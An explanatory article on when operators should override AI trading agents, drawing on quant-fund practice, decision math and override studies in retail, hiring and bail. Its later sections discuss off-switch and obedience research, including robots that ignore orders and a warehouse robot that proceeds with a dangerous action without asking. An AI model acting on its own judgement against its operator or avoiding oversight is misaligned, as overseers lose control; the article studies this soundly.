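# When a human should override a trading agent

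## What does it mean to override a trading agent?

A trading agent is software that chooses and places trades in a financial market without a human deciding each one. It may use fixed rules, a statistical model or a language model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The operator is the person or trading desk that is responsible for the agent and can intervene. An override is any human act that replaces what the agent would have done, from refusing one order to selling everything the agent holds.

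Professional fund managers have long disagreed about whether overrides help. Private investors now face the same question, because several brokers began letting customers hand their accounts to AI agents in 2026.

### From data to order

*Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (Fabozzi, Focardi and Jonas, 2008), a study for the Research Foundation of CFA Institute, divides a model-driven investment process into three parts. An input system supplies the data. A forecasting engine uses the data to estimate future returns and risks, and a portfolio construction engine turns those estimates into a list of holdings. The last part can be an optimiser, which searches for the best trade-off between return and risk, or a simple rule such as "buy the stocks with the highest forecasts, but replace only a few at a time". The agent then compares the list with what the account already holds and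 sends orders for the difference.

Human judgement can enter at any stage. A manager can build an opinion into the model as a Bayesian prior, a starting probability that the model updates with data. The opinion then becomes part of the agent, which applies it every day. A manager overrides the agent when they replace the model's forecast with their own or remove an order from the final list.

How much an operator can inspect before overriding a trading agent depends on the kind of agent. If the agent follows a rule such as "buy when the 50-day average price rises above the 200-day average", the operator can read the rule, check the two averages and know exactly why the agent placed the order.

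A statistical agent's decisions are harder to explain. Many of these agents use linear regression, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, so the operator can see that a forecast came mostly from, say, a low share price relative to earnings. The operator will have more trouble explaining why a weight has the value it does. It was chosen to fit past data, and Fabozzi and colleagues stress that in financial data the true signal is small compared with the noise. More complex models don't provide even this breakdown by input.

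With a language-model agent, the operator writes instructions in plain English and the model calls tools to carry them out. The tools listed in *Trading with your agent*, from the broker Robinhood, include ones that fetch the account's holdings, its buying power and live prices for up to 20 stocks. A log of these calls is good evidence of which data the agent fetched. The model's written explanation of a trade is weaker evidence, because it is also generated text and may not match the computation that produced the order. Running the agent again may not help either. *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (Adoni, 2026) reports that in recent public contests with real money, leading models made very different decisions on identical instructions. Christiana Aristidou, a technology lawyer whom Adoni interviewed, expects the first issue in a lawsuit to be whether anyone can reconstruct what happened.

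### The forms of override

Suppose an agent manages $100,000, with $4,000 in each of twenty stocks and $20,000 in cash. It generates an order to buy $5,000 of shares in a bank, but the operator thinks the bank has lent too much against falling property. (The case is invented, but a manager gave Fabozzi and colleagues one much like it, in which a model suggests buying a German bank while the firm's analyst knows that German banks hold a lot of subprime debt.) The operator has five options, listed here roughly from mildest to strongest.

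| Override | What the operator does | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | Refuses this order | The $5,000 stays in cash and the agent keeps running |
| Resize | Cuts the order to $1,000 | The account takes a fifth of the intended risk on the bank |
| Changed setting | Lowers the cap on any one stock from 5% to 2% of the account | The agent buys $2,000 of the bank and applies the cap to later trades too |
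| Halt | Stops the agent from sending new orders | The $80,000 already in stocks stays there |
| Flatten | Closes every position | The account holds only cash, less the cost of selling |

An override's effects can differ from what its place in the ranking suggests. A veto may last only a day, since the agent will probably generate the same order tomorrow from the same data. The changed setting can have a larger effect than it appears to, because all twenty existing positions stand at 4% of the account. If the new cap covers them as well, the agent must sell half of each, for a total of $40,000 in sales, all because the operator doubted one bank. A halt leaves the account fully exposed, even though it feels safe. If the twenty stocks fall by 10%, the account loses $8,000, and the agent can't sell any of them on the way down. Flattening ends that exposure, but it does so by selling twenty positions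 the operator had no objection to.

Brokers already offer some of these controls to the public. According to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026), the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced a limit on each trade, a cap on trading over 24 hours and an "auto-stop", which halts the agent once the portfolio has lost a percentage that the customer chose. A limit set before trading starts is best thought of as part of the agent's design, but tightening it later in response to a particular order is an override.

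### Disagreement and malfunction

The operator who vetoes the bank trade may think the agent is working as designed but is wrong about the bank. Or she may suspect a fault. For example, the bank may have split its shares two for one overnight, taking the price from $50 to $25. If the agent's data feed missed the split, the stock would look half as expensive as it did yesterday.

She can check the suspected fault in minutes by comparing the agent's data with the exchange's. To test her opinion of the bank, she has to wait and see what the share price does, and even then a single outcome proves little, because sound forecasts in finance often fail. A bad data feed is a reason to halt trading because it casts doubt on every order that depends on it, while a low opinion of one bank is no reason to stop trading everything else.

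Some cases fit neither description. Suppose the bank's auditor resigned an hour ago and the agent reads only quarterly accounts. The agent is working properly, but the operator has more than a hunch. She has private information, meaning a relevant fact that the agent cannot take into account. Much of the practical case for overriding rests on cases like this.

Quantitative managers have their own terms for part of this distinction. One told Fabozzi and colleagues that "oversight" is a reality check that leaves the model's forecast alone, while "overlay" adds a human view on top and can do harm. The two can overlap. Managers count pulling an order because of bad news as oversight, but whoever pulls it is judging that the price does not yet reflect the news, which is a view about the market.

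### "We never override the computer"

Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded the hedge fund firm Renaissance Technologies, told an audience at San Francisco State University in 2014, "We never override the computer," according to Benzinga's *Jim Simons Stood By One Quant Investing Rule*.

He reasoned that a firm can't test overrides the way it tests a model. A firm tests a model by running it on past prices, and the result describes the model acting alone. If the boss can change a trade, the test no longer describes what the firm is running, because nobody can find out what the boss would have done on each day of the past. The rule still lets the firm improve the model, since it can run a revision through the same historical test before using it.

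People quote the rule because Renaissance's Medallion fund earned roughly 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, but that record does not show that the rule produced the returns. A firm with forecasts that good might have done nearly as well, or better, if people had vetoed a few trades. Simons was also speaking seven years after the sudden rout among quantitative funds in August 2007, which had made the rule harder to follow at Renaissance itself.

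Other firms have people review trades before they go through. Patrick Houweling, a portfolio manager at the Dutch firm Robeco, told Institutional Investor that analysts there examine every purchase for the quantitative credit funds. He asks them, "Did the model do anything stupid?" He called the process 95% systematic, with the analysts supplying the other 5%. They look only for dangers that the model does not measure, such as fraud or a lawsuit, and do not redo its work. In the running example, a Robeco analyst could reject the bank because of a fraud inquiry but not because it looked expensive.

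Michael Hunstad, head of quantitative strategies at Northern Trust Asset Management, credited his portfolio managers' decisions with a third of the excess return of one 25-year-old fund of small American companies. He argued that a human can react to an event like the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX well before it shows up in historical financial data. He also thinks people are often better judges of whether a trade is worth its cost, so his figure may combine the gains from better stock choices and cheaper trading. The figure is his estimate of his own team's value, and to check it an outsider would need a counterfactual record, a running account of what the model would have earned without human intervention.

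Simons's objection also applies to the last look, because a historical test of Robeco's model doesn't include the analysts' vetoes. But vetoes can do less damage than unrestricted overrides, because an analyst who can only refuse purchases cannot fill a fund with personal favourites. The firm can also later compare the bonds the analysts refused with the ones it bought instead.

### What quantitative managers reported in 2007

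In 2007 Fabozzi and colleagues surveyed a wider group of 31 asset managers, 15 American and 16 European, and interviewed some managers and consultants at length. Two-thirds of the participants ran model-driven processes that allowed only 5–10% discretion or oversight. It is unclear what the percentage refers to (trades, decisions, money), so the figure is best read as "very little".

Managers most often stepped in because of news or rumours about a company that the model did not cover, or because a position was unusually large. They also wanted to make sure the numbers made sense. One head of quantitative equity said his process was 95% model-driven, but his team did a "sanity check" of the trading list and would remove a trade if necessary. Some firms were more closely involved in extreme markets, and one allowed itself a little discretion over risk but none over the model.

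Managers in the survey also responded to the statement that the most effective process combines quantitative tools with a fundamental overlay, meaning the judgement of analysts who study individual companies. Of the participants, 68% disagreed, 26% agreed and 6% had no opinion. A consultant who also disagreed thought it was better to work out why a model falls short and change it than to let emotion in through an overlay. Managers who agreed said some information is very hard to put into a model. Some participants thought human judgement was most valuable in a crisis, but one source thought an overlay would have been disastrous in July and August 2007 because the market was moving too fast.

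The survey collected opinions from a small group of managers when many of their models had just lost a great deal of money, and it did not measure whether the overrides made or lost money. It is still useful as history. Most of these managers rejected the overlay in principle but kept some human check in practice, which puts them somewhere between Simons and Northern Trust.

### AI agents in brokerage accounts

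Private investors got their own trading agents in 2026. These agents usually connect to brokers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* defines as an open standard that lets AI agents connect to outside apps and services and act in them. In May, Robinhood (2026) began letting customers' own agents trade shares from a separate account holding only the money the customer put into it. By August, Adoni counted ten major brokers and platforms with such connections, nine of which allowed Anthropic's Claude.

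Robinhood then removed the technical work in late September, when it began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers ready-made agents that run on OpenAI and Anthropic models (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). By then, more than 150,000 customers had opened accounts for their own agents. Roberts also reports that agents were "transacting" nearly 30 million times a day on the platform. That can hardly mean completed trades, because Charles Schwab, with $13.33 trillion of client assets, reported a daily average of 10.7 million trades in *Schwab Announces Platform Enhancements Including MCP Server*. The Robinhood number more likely includes requests for prices and account data.

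Brokers differ in how much they let these agents do alone, and sources sometimes disagree about what a broker allows. Roberts describes confirmation before each trade at Robinhood as opt-in, but according to the company's own product page, *Put institutional power to work*, approvals are on by default. If so, Robinhood customers can veto every order unless they choose to give up that power. According to NerdWallet's *5 Brokerage Features We're Excited for in 2027*, Public, a smaller broker, lets its agents repeat trades to automate a strategy, while the assistants at Cash App and Interactive Brokers handle only one-off actions. Interactive Brokers may since have gone much further. In *Interactive Brokers Adds AI Search and Earnings Summaries*, Chen (2026) reported in December that eligible clients there can authorise AI agents to trade shares and options without confirming each order, but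 the source is a short news item, not the broker's own announcement.

Large banks moved the other way in October, at least on agents that log in with a customer's password. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Schwab among the firms refusing such logins, while Wells Fargo rewrote its terms to put the risk on the customer. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, confirmed his firm's policy in Cohen (2026), *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts*. Within weeks Schwab was piloting its own connection, through which selected clients could place trades using Claude with "the client in-the-loop", so its objection was evidently to agents it had not authorised.

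A customer who connects an agent becomes its operator, usually without a trading desk's training or staff. Robinhood makes customers responsible for monitoring positions and checking that the agent works as intended. In the same notice, it warns that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time".

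## When the agent and the operator disagree, whose judgement should prevail?

When an operator disagrees with her trading agent, she should follow whichever judgement is more likely to be right about the trade, unless one kind of mistake would cost much more than the other. The bank trade from the running example, in which the agent wants to buy $5,000 of shares and the operator has doubts, illustrates this.

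### How often each is right when they disagree

Suppose the agent and the operator each predict whether a share will rise or fall over the next month. The agent is right 55% of the time and the operator 52%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other.

The agent and the operator disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The agent alone is right on 0.55 × 0.48 = 26.4% of trades, and the operator alone on 0.52 × 0.45 = 23.4%. They disagree on 49.8% of trades, and the agent is right on about 53% of those (26.4 ÷ 49.8).

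So the better forecaster is right in only 53% of disagreements. The operator would also struggle to learn from experience whether she or the agent is better, because she would need about 1,100 disagreements to distinguish 53% from 50% with reasonable confidence.

Private information makes a much bigger difference. If the operator has just heard that the bank's auditor resigned, and she is right 70% of the time when she has that kind of information, the agent is right in only about 34% of their disagreements. The 70% has to be measured on similar cases, because her accuracy across all trades is a poor guide to how well she does when she has real news. The agent's 55% is also a poor guide to its accuracy in these cases, since it comes mostly from days without such news.

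| Operator's accuracy | Both right | How often they disagree | Agent right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52%, independent errors | 28.6% of trades | 50% | 53% |
| 52%, overlapping errors | 50% of trades | 7% | 71% |
| 70%, independent errors | 38.5% of trades | 48% | 34% |

In the middle row, the agent and the operator rely on the same accounts, news and past prices, so they tend to be wrong together. They rarely disagree, but when they do, the agent is right 71% of the time, even though each is as accurate overall as before. The operator has little to add because the agent's forecast already includes most of what she knows.

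People tend to overlook how much their own information overlaps with the AI's. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this mistake "correlation neglect", and in their model the benefit of AI advice depends partly on how much it adds to what the person already knows. Radiologists made the same mistake in a study by Nikhil Agarwal and others, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Similarly, an operator's worry about falling property prices may add nothing new if the agent has already marked the bank down for its falling share price.

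### What each mistake would cost

Let G be the gain the operator gives up if she refuses a good trade, L the loss she avoids if she refuses a bad one, and p the probability that the trade is bad. Letting the agent go ahead is worth (1 − p) × G − p × L on average. Refusing is worth nothing either way. She should therefore refuse when

p > G / (G + L)

If the bank order will either gain or lose $200, the threshold is 50%, so the operator should side with whoever is more likely to be right. In an ordinary disagreement, the agent has a 47% chance of being wrong, so she should let the order go through, although its average gain is only about $12.

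If the order could instead gain $200 but lose $800, the threshold falls to 20%. An operator who puts the chance of a loss at 30% should refuse the order even though the agent is probably right, because she would lose $100 on average (0.3 × $800 − 0.7 × $200).

The 20% threshold can't apply to the everyday trades of an agent that makes money. An agent that is right 55% of the time, with losses four times the size of its gains, would lose $250 on the average order, and nobody should run it. The threshold can apply to unusual situations, such as a suspected data fault that would make the agent send the same bad order hundreds of times, or a position bought with so much borrowed money that the broker might sell it at the worst moment.

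The threshold is higher when stopping costs money. Refusing a new order costs nothing beyond the missed gain, but selling twenty existing positions means paying fees and accepting slightly worse prices. If that cost is c, the threshold rises to (G + c) / (G + L). With c at $100, the operator in the $200-or-$800 case should act only when the chance of a loss exceeds 30%.

A halt is harder to value because it prevents only the losses that new orders would have caused. An operator who counts the whole account as "loss avoided" will halt the agent too readily.

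### Moving part of the way

The operator doesn't have to choose one forecast and discard the other. She can average them and resize the order to match. J. M. Bates and Clive Granger worked out the best weights in 1969, and Clemen (1990), in *Combining forecasts*, ranks them and D. J. Reid as the first to develop a general method for this and apply it to real problems. The best weight on the agent's forecast is

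w = (σh² − ρσaσh) / (σa² + σh² − 2ρσaσh)

where σa and σh are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the agent's and the human's errors, and ρ is the correlation between those errors. The operator gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. The formula holds if neither forecast is systematically too high or too low.

If an operator's errors are typically twice as large as the agent's (σa = 1, σh = 2) and ρ = 0.3, the agent's forecast gets a weight of 3.4 / 3.8, or 89.5%, and the operator's gets about a tenth. If the agent expects the bank's shares to return 6% and the operator expects them to lose 4%, the combined forecast is a gain of about 5%. An agent that sizes its orders in proportion to its forecasts would then buy about $4,100 of shares instead of $5,000.

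Here, even the best weights reduce the variance of the forecast error by only 4% compared with following the agent alone. If the correlation rises to 0.5, the operator's weight falls to zero. Her forecast would still be useful to someone who had no agent, but it adds nothing to the agent's forecast.

If she has private information that cuts her typical error to half the agent's, the weights swap and her judgement gets nearly 90%. The right weight depends heavily on the case, but *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, a paper in *Management Science*, hypothesizes that people use much the same weight every time, whether or not they know something valuable. As a result, according to *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), which cites work by Balakrishnan and colleagues, people rely too much on an algorithm when their own insight is worth more and too little when it is worth less.

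Calculating the weights from past data is also risky. Weights that ought to be optimal often do worse on new data than a simple average, a version of the problem that economists call the forecast combination puzzle. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) offers a correction that makes such weights competitive, but an operator with a short record still couldn't estimate them reliably. If she had 50 pairs of past forecasts and estimated a correlation of 0.3, the true value could easily lie anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55. Over that range, her best weight runs from 19% to slightly below zero.

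A simple average also works poorly when one forecaster is much worse than the other. In the example above, equal weights would make the error variance 55% larger than the agent's alone. An operator without private information would do better to leave the order unchanged.

Averaging is also the wrong response to a malfunction. If the agent rates the bank's shares as cheap because its data feed missed a two-for-one split, the operator should give its forecast no weight. A 10% adjustment would leave most of the error in place.

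### Broken legs

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of when to override a formula. Suppose a formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then you learn that he has just broken his leg. You should ignore the formula, because the broken leg will almost certainly keep him at home and the formula doesn't account for it. Broken legs are too rare to show up in the data behind the formula.

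Meehl generally preferred formulas to expert judgement, and he meant the broken leg as a narrow exception. A broken leg is easy to verify, and it almost certainly prevents a trip to the cinema. The operator's worry about property loans is much weaker evidence. She doesn't know that the loans are bad, and shares in banks with bad loans sometimes go up.

In trading, it also matters whether other investors have heard the news. Suppose the bank's shares fell 15% within minutes of the auditor's resignation. If a 15% fall is about right, the operator can't expect to profit by selling now, so the news doesn't support flattening the account. She still has a good reason to veto the purchase, because an agent that compares today's lower price with last quarter's accounts will rate the shares as cheaper than before, even though the news has removed the reason to buy them.

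Operators see too many broken legs partly because real ones are rare. Suppose 2% of the agent's orders have one. The operator notices 90% of these, but she also mistakenly sees one in 10% of the other orders. Out of 1,000 orders, she correctly vetoes 18 and wrongly vetoes 98, so about five in six of her vetoes are mistakes.

An operator who wrongly vetoes 98 orders and correctly vetoes 18 can still come out ahead if the correct vetoes prevent large enough losses. If the agent is right 55% of the time and gains or loses $200 per trade, an ordinary order earns $20 on average, so the 98 mistaken vetoes cost her $1,960. She saves $14,400 if each correct veto prevents an $800 loss, but only $1,800 if each prevents a $100 loss, in which case she would have done better to leave the agent alone.

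Her best chance of improving is to veto fewer ordinary orders. If she cut her false alarms from 10% to 1%, she would avoid 88 mistakes, while learning to spot every real broken leg would add only two correct vetoes. Vetoing less takes discipline, because almost every company has some bad news that could be a reason to refuse its shares. People in other fields find it hard too. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it in bail cases.

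### When should an agent wait for a human?

AI safety researchers have also studied human intervention from the agent's side. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine has a reason to let a human switch it off. The robot in their game can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the human either allows it or presses the switch. The robot's goal is to give the human what she wants, but only she knows for sure what that is.

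For the bank order, the agent estimates a 55% chance of gaining $200 and a 45% chance of losing $200, so buying at once is worth $20 on average. If it waits for a human who knows which will happen, she allows the good trades and blocks the bad ones, and the average rises to 0.55 × $200 = $110. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a human who always chooses correctly is never worse than acting alone, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either way.

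The result depends on how often the operator is right. If she judges good and bad trades correctly only 52% of the time, waiting for her is worth $14, less than the $20 from buying at once. If she is right 70% of the time, waiting is worth $50. The two options are worth the same when she is right 55% of the time, which is also the agent's accuracy. This fits the earlier rule of siding with the better forecaster when the possible gain and loss are equal.

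Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a more realistic human, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the benefit of waiting is

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's approval responds to the true value of the action, and Pr(C) is the probability that she reverses the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is very unsure and the human is perceptive, but not when the robot has good reason to be confident and the human is erratic. The paper's example of the second case is a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related conclusion that if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if the robot is uncertain.

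Making an agent more uncertain than the evidence justifies doesn't solve the problem. In the simulations, this made a robot more willing to wait but less useful to its owner. Its usefulness fell further when it had more actions to choose from, which is a concern for an agent that picks from thousands of shares.

The robot in the game is uncertain about what the human wants, which she knows. The main difficulty in applying the game to a trading desk is that the trading agent is mostly uncertain about next month's share price, which the operator doesn't know either.

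The game is a much better model when the disagreement is about the operator's own aims. If she needs the $20,000 in cash for a house deposit in March, or doesn't want to own shares in any bank, the agent should defer to her however good its forecasts are.

In the game, waiting also costs nothing. In a market, the price can move while the agent waits for an answer. Waiting for the operator who is right 70% of the time is worth $30 more than buying at once, so it is worthwhile only if the delay costs less than $30. An agent that trades on forecasts for the next few minutes may lose more from the delay than it gains from her judgement.

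Today's trading agents also don't necessarily choose whether to wait in the way the robot does. A moving-average rule has no beliefs about its operator, and a broker can block an agent's orders without the agent's cooperation. The result is therefore more useful for deciding when an agent should pause for approval than for predicting what the agent will do. That decision comes up many times, and *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the repeated case by letting an AI choose each time between acting and asking.

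### When each knows something the other doesn't

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the machine knows. It proves that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, it can safely make the decision alone. On a trading desk, each side usually knows something relevant that the other doesn't. The agent may have processed thousands of prices that the operator has never looked at, while she knows about the auditor.

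Their main example is a computer assistant that has some code for deleting files. The user knows whether her computer runs an old or a new operating system, and the assistant knows which system the code suits. Both possibilities are equally likely on each side. Running the wrong code does little harm on the new system but crashes the old one:

| User's system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
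| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks but can't say which code it has, the user's best policy is to approve on the new system and refuse on the old one, which earns 1 point on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75 points. Asking about new code is worthwhile because the user's knowledge can prevent a crash.

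A trading agent should place small, routine orders without asking, but it should ask the operator about orders where a fact only the operator knows could prevent a large loss. The operator would have to decide in advance which kinds of orders the agent should ask about, because an agent can't recognise the importance of a fact it has never encountered.

Garber and colleagues also show that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can make the decision alone. Language-model agents have an advantage here because the operator can type "the auditor resigned an hour ago" and ask for a new forecast, which she can't do with a moving-average rule. She still has to judge whether the model gives the news the right weight.

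The agent may have information the operator needs, too. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to pull an item from a high shelf. Its sensors show that a bracket is failing, but its human supervisor can't see this. A safe retrieval gains 430 and a dangerous one loses 840, so she should step in if she thinks the chance of danger is above 430 / 1,270, or about 34%. She puts it at 30%, so she would let the robot proceed even if it asked. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and wouldn't change her decision, so the robot goes ahead with the dangerous retrieval without asking.

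The supervisor used the right formula with the information she had. If she and the robot had both understood that it asks only when it has detected danger, she would have taken the request as a warning and stopped the robot. Tong suggests designing systems so that requests are credible, or scarce enough to be informative. By that reasoning, if an agent asks for approval of every order, its requests don't help the operator tell which orders to worry about.

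Tong's robot can only act or ask, while a trading agent that recognised an order as bad could withhold it. A warning is more useful when the agent detects something odd that it can't interpret, such as a share price that has halved overnight.

### What obedience costs

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines what an owner gives up if her robot always follows orders. In the paper's model, the owner knows what she wants but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot gradually infers what she wants from her past orders and can ignore the latest one.

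"Should Robots Be Obedient?" defines the "autonomy advantage" as the extra reward a robot earns, on average, compared with following each order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero. One that makes the best use of what it has learned never does worse than that on average, and it eventually does better if the human makes mistakes. An erratic human gives the robot more room to improve on her orders, but the robot also takes longer to learn what she wants because her orders are less informative.

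This depends on the robot having the right model. When Milli and colleagues simulated robots whose models left out some of the things the human cared about, the robots disobeyed too often and could do worse than if they had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant factors to the models did much less harm. It made the robots more obedient than necessary, but they still did better than if they had always obeyed.

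The researchers also found a way to detect a model that leaves something out. The robot obeys for a trial period, which lasted ten orders in their simulation. Treating each order as the first it has received, it infers the preferences that would best explain the order and checks whether it would have chosen the same action given those preferences. With an adequate model, the actions should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model probably lacks something important and the robot should keep obeying.

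An agent that reads only quarterly accounts would miss the news that an auditor had resigned. The operator could try a similar test by checking whether any sensible weighting of the agent's inputs would reproduce her vetoes. If none does, she is responding to something outside those inputs, but it may only be fear after a bad week. In the model, the human's orders reflect only what she wants plus random error, so the test can't be used to separate useful knowledge from fear. To find out which it is, the operator has to check how the vetoed trades would have turned out.

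Two other assumptions fit a trading desk badly. Most of the analysis treats each decision as separate from the next, but a veto today changes what the account holds tomorrow. It also assumes the robot can refuse an order, and few operators would accept an agent that ignored a halt. The restraint therefore has to come from the operator, who can decide in advance to leave certain decisions to the agent, or all of them, as under Simons's rule at Renaissance.

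The autonomy advantage is still useful for an operator to track. It is what the agent would have earned alone, according to the counterfactual record, minus what the account earned with her overrides. If the difference is positive over a long period, her overrides are costing her money.

Milli and colleagues want robots to eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but they want today's robots to err on the side of obedience because the robots' models are so likely to be wrong. For trading agents, that advice is most convincing when the order is to halt, because ignoring a justified halt could cost most of the account, far more than the few days of profit that obeying a mistaken one may cost.

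## What happens when people override algorithms outside finance?

Researchers have estimated that, outside finance, overrides on average made sales forecasts slightly better but led to worse results in decisions about shop stock, job applicants and criminal defendants. The effects varied widely by kind of override and, in the criminal cases, by judge.

### Adjusted sales forecasts

Overrides of sales forecasts are the easiest to score. Companies use software to forecast demand for each product from its past sales, and planners then raise or lower the forecast. If the company saves both versions, anyone can compare them with what customers bought, because the planner's change has little effect on how much customers want.

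In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, planners' adjustments to the algorithms' forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger adjustments tended to help more, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy.

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, think this is because senior managers will notice if a large adjustment goes wrong, so planners make one only when they have a good reason, such as a coming promotion that isn't in the software's data. Many small adjustments are tweaks, or hedges by planners who don't trust their own information. If this is right, the size of an adjustment is a sign of how good the planner's information is, and an operator with a weak doubt about a trade wouldn't make it better founded by acting on it more forcefully.

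It also mattered whether people raised or lowered the forecast. *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006) gives separate results for each at three manufacturers, which made food, medicines and household products. The errors below are the gap between forecast and actual sales, as a percentage of actual sales.

| Planner's adjustment | Average error before | Average error after | Median error before | Median error after |
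|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised the forecast | 29.1% | 39.6% | 20.2% | 17.6% |
| Lowered the forecast | 46.9% | 26.6% | 20.7% | 15.7% |

Across all these adjustments, the average error fell by only 3.6 percentage points. Lowering forecasts cut it by about 20 points, but raising them added more than 10. The median error fell even when planners raised forecasts, so most of the added error came from a minority of very inaccurate increases. An operator who judged her overrides by the typical result could also miss a minority of very bad ones.

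The percentages exaggerate the contrast, because a forecast can be several hundred per cent too high but never more than 100% too low. Planners moved the forecast the wrong way 34% of the time when they raised it and 28% of the time when they lowered it, which is a fairer comparison. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism, encouraged by enthusiastic colleagues in sales and marketing.

The fourth company, a retailer, seemed to do far worse, because its planners' upward adjustments raised the average error from 32% to 65%. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the planners were often estimating how much stock would prevent a shortage, which is higher than the most likely sales. A trading operator also has to record what an override is for. If she sells shares to pay for a house, a later rise in their price doesn't make the sale a mistake.

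The retailer's planners improved the forecasts they lowered, cutting the average error from 40.9% to 28.5%. But assuming that sales would stay the same as in the latest week would have given an error of only 24.5% on those products. An operator's overrides could likewise improve a poor trading agent and still leave her with less money than an index fund would have.

### An experiment with car parts

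A shop can't both keep and remove a product, so nobody can observe both outcomes there. Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020) addressed this problem with a randomised trial at a car-parts retailer, described in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*.

The retailer's algorithm recommended removing poorly performing products from particular stores, and the company's buyers rejected more than half of these recommendations. For 12 months, the retailer followed the buyers' decisions in some stores and ignored them in others chosen at random. The trial covered more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University, where Kushwaha teaches.

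The buyers' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall. They increased it by more than 23% for products new to the market, but reduced it for products that were mature or in decline, which made up the vast majority of the company's products.

The algorithm has no sales history for a new product, but the buyers could ask suppliers about it. While a car is under warranty, its owner usually gets replacement parts through a dealer, who orders them from the original manufacturer. The manufacturer can therefore see demand for a part before independent shops do. Kesavan and Kushwaha learned from interviews that buyers and suppliers constantly discuss this demand. These conversations could plausibly explain the gain, although the trial didn't test this directly by varying what the buyers knew.

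The buyers could also make only one kind of override. They could keep a product that the algorithm would have dropped, much as an operator might stop her agent from selling a share she owns. We can't tell from the result how well they would have chosen which products to drop.

If the same pattern continued, the retailer could keep most of the benefit by allowing overrides only for new products. The researchers and the company have also discussed having buyers choose the products and the algorithm decide which stores should stock them.

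### Hiring against a test's advice

Employers face a harder version of the problem, because they never learn how a rejected applicant would have done in the job. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the results but could hire whomever they liked.

An earlier version of *Discretion in Hiring* describes how 131 locations adopted a hiring test at different times, which let the researchers compare hires made with and without it. Testing increased how long new workers stayed by about 15%. Among managers who had similar applicants to choose from, those who more often overrode the test made worse hires on average.

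The hiring evidence is weaker than the evidence from the car-parts trial because managers were not randomly assigned to make more exceptions. Managers who make many exceptions may also run workplaces that people want to leave, and comparing similar groups of applicants only partly corrects for this. The finding also covers each manager's hires as a whole, so some of the exceptions may have been good.

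### Judges who overrode a risk score

The most detailed evidence comes from the bail study by Angelova and colleagues, in which 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it. The study covers 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city from October 2016 to March 2020. The algorithm scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial, and a judge decided. The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

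Judges aimed to release most defendants while keeping missed court dates and new arrests low. But nobody could find out whether a detained defendant would have missed court or been arrested again. So depending on what one assumes about detained defendants, anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges could have been doing worse than the algorithm.

The researchers narrowed that range by using the fact that judges were assigned almost at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar people. If one judge released nearly everyone with a low risk score, the misconduct rate in that group would be a good estimate for all low-scoring defendants, including those whom stricter judges detained. The researchers extrapolated from the actual judges' rates to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone were released.

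They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

ΔM = (judge's misconduct rate) − (algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases the same share of defendants)

For example, suppose a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants and 16 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 20%. If the rate would have been 17% among the 80 defendants with the lowest predicted risk, the judge's choices raised the misconduct rate by 3 percentage points. The comparison uses the same release rate for both because otherwise a judge who was only more lenient than the algorithm could look like a poor forecaster.

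The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done as well or better by choosing at random when to override the algorithm.

The 90% figure describes the group much better than it describes any one judge. The judges handled about 600 cases each on average, and the researchers still found most of the individual estimates too imprecise to show reliably how good a particular judge was. A private investor probably has far fewer overrides to judge herself by.

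### What the best judges did differently

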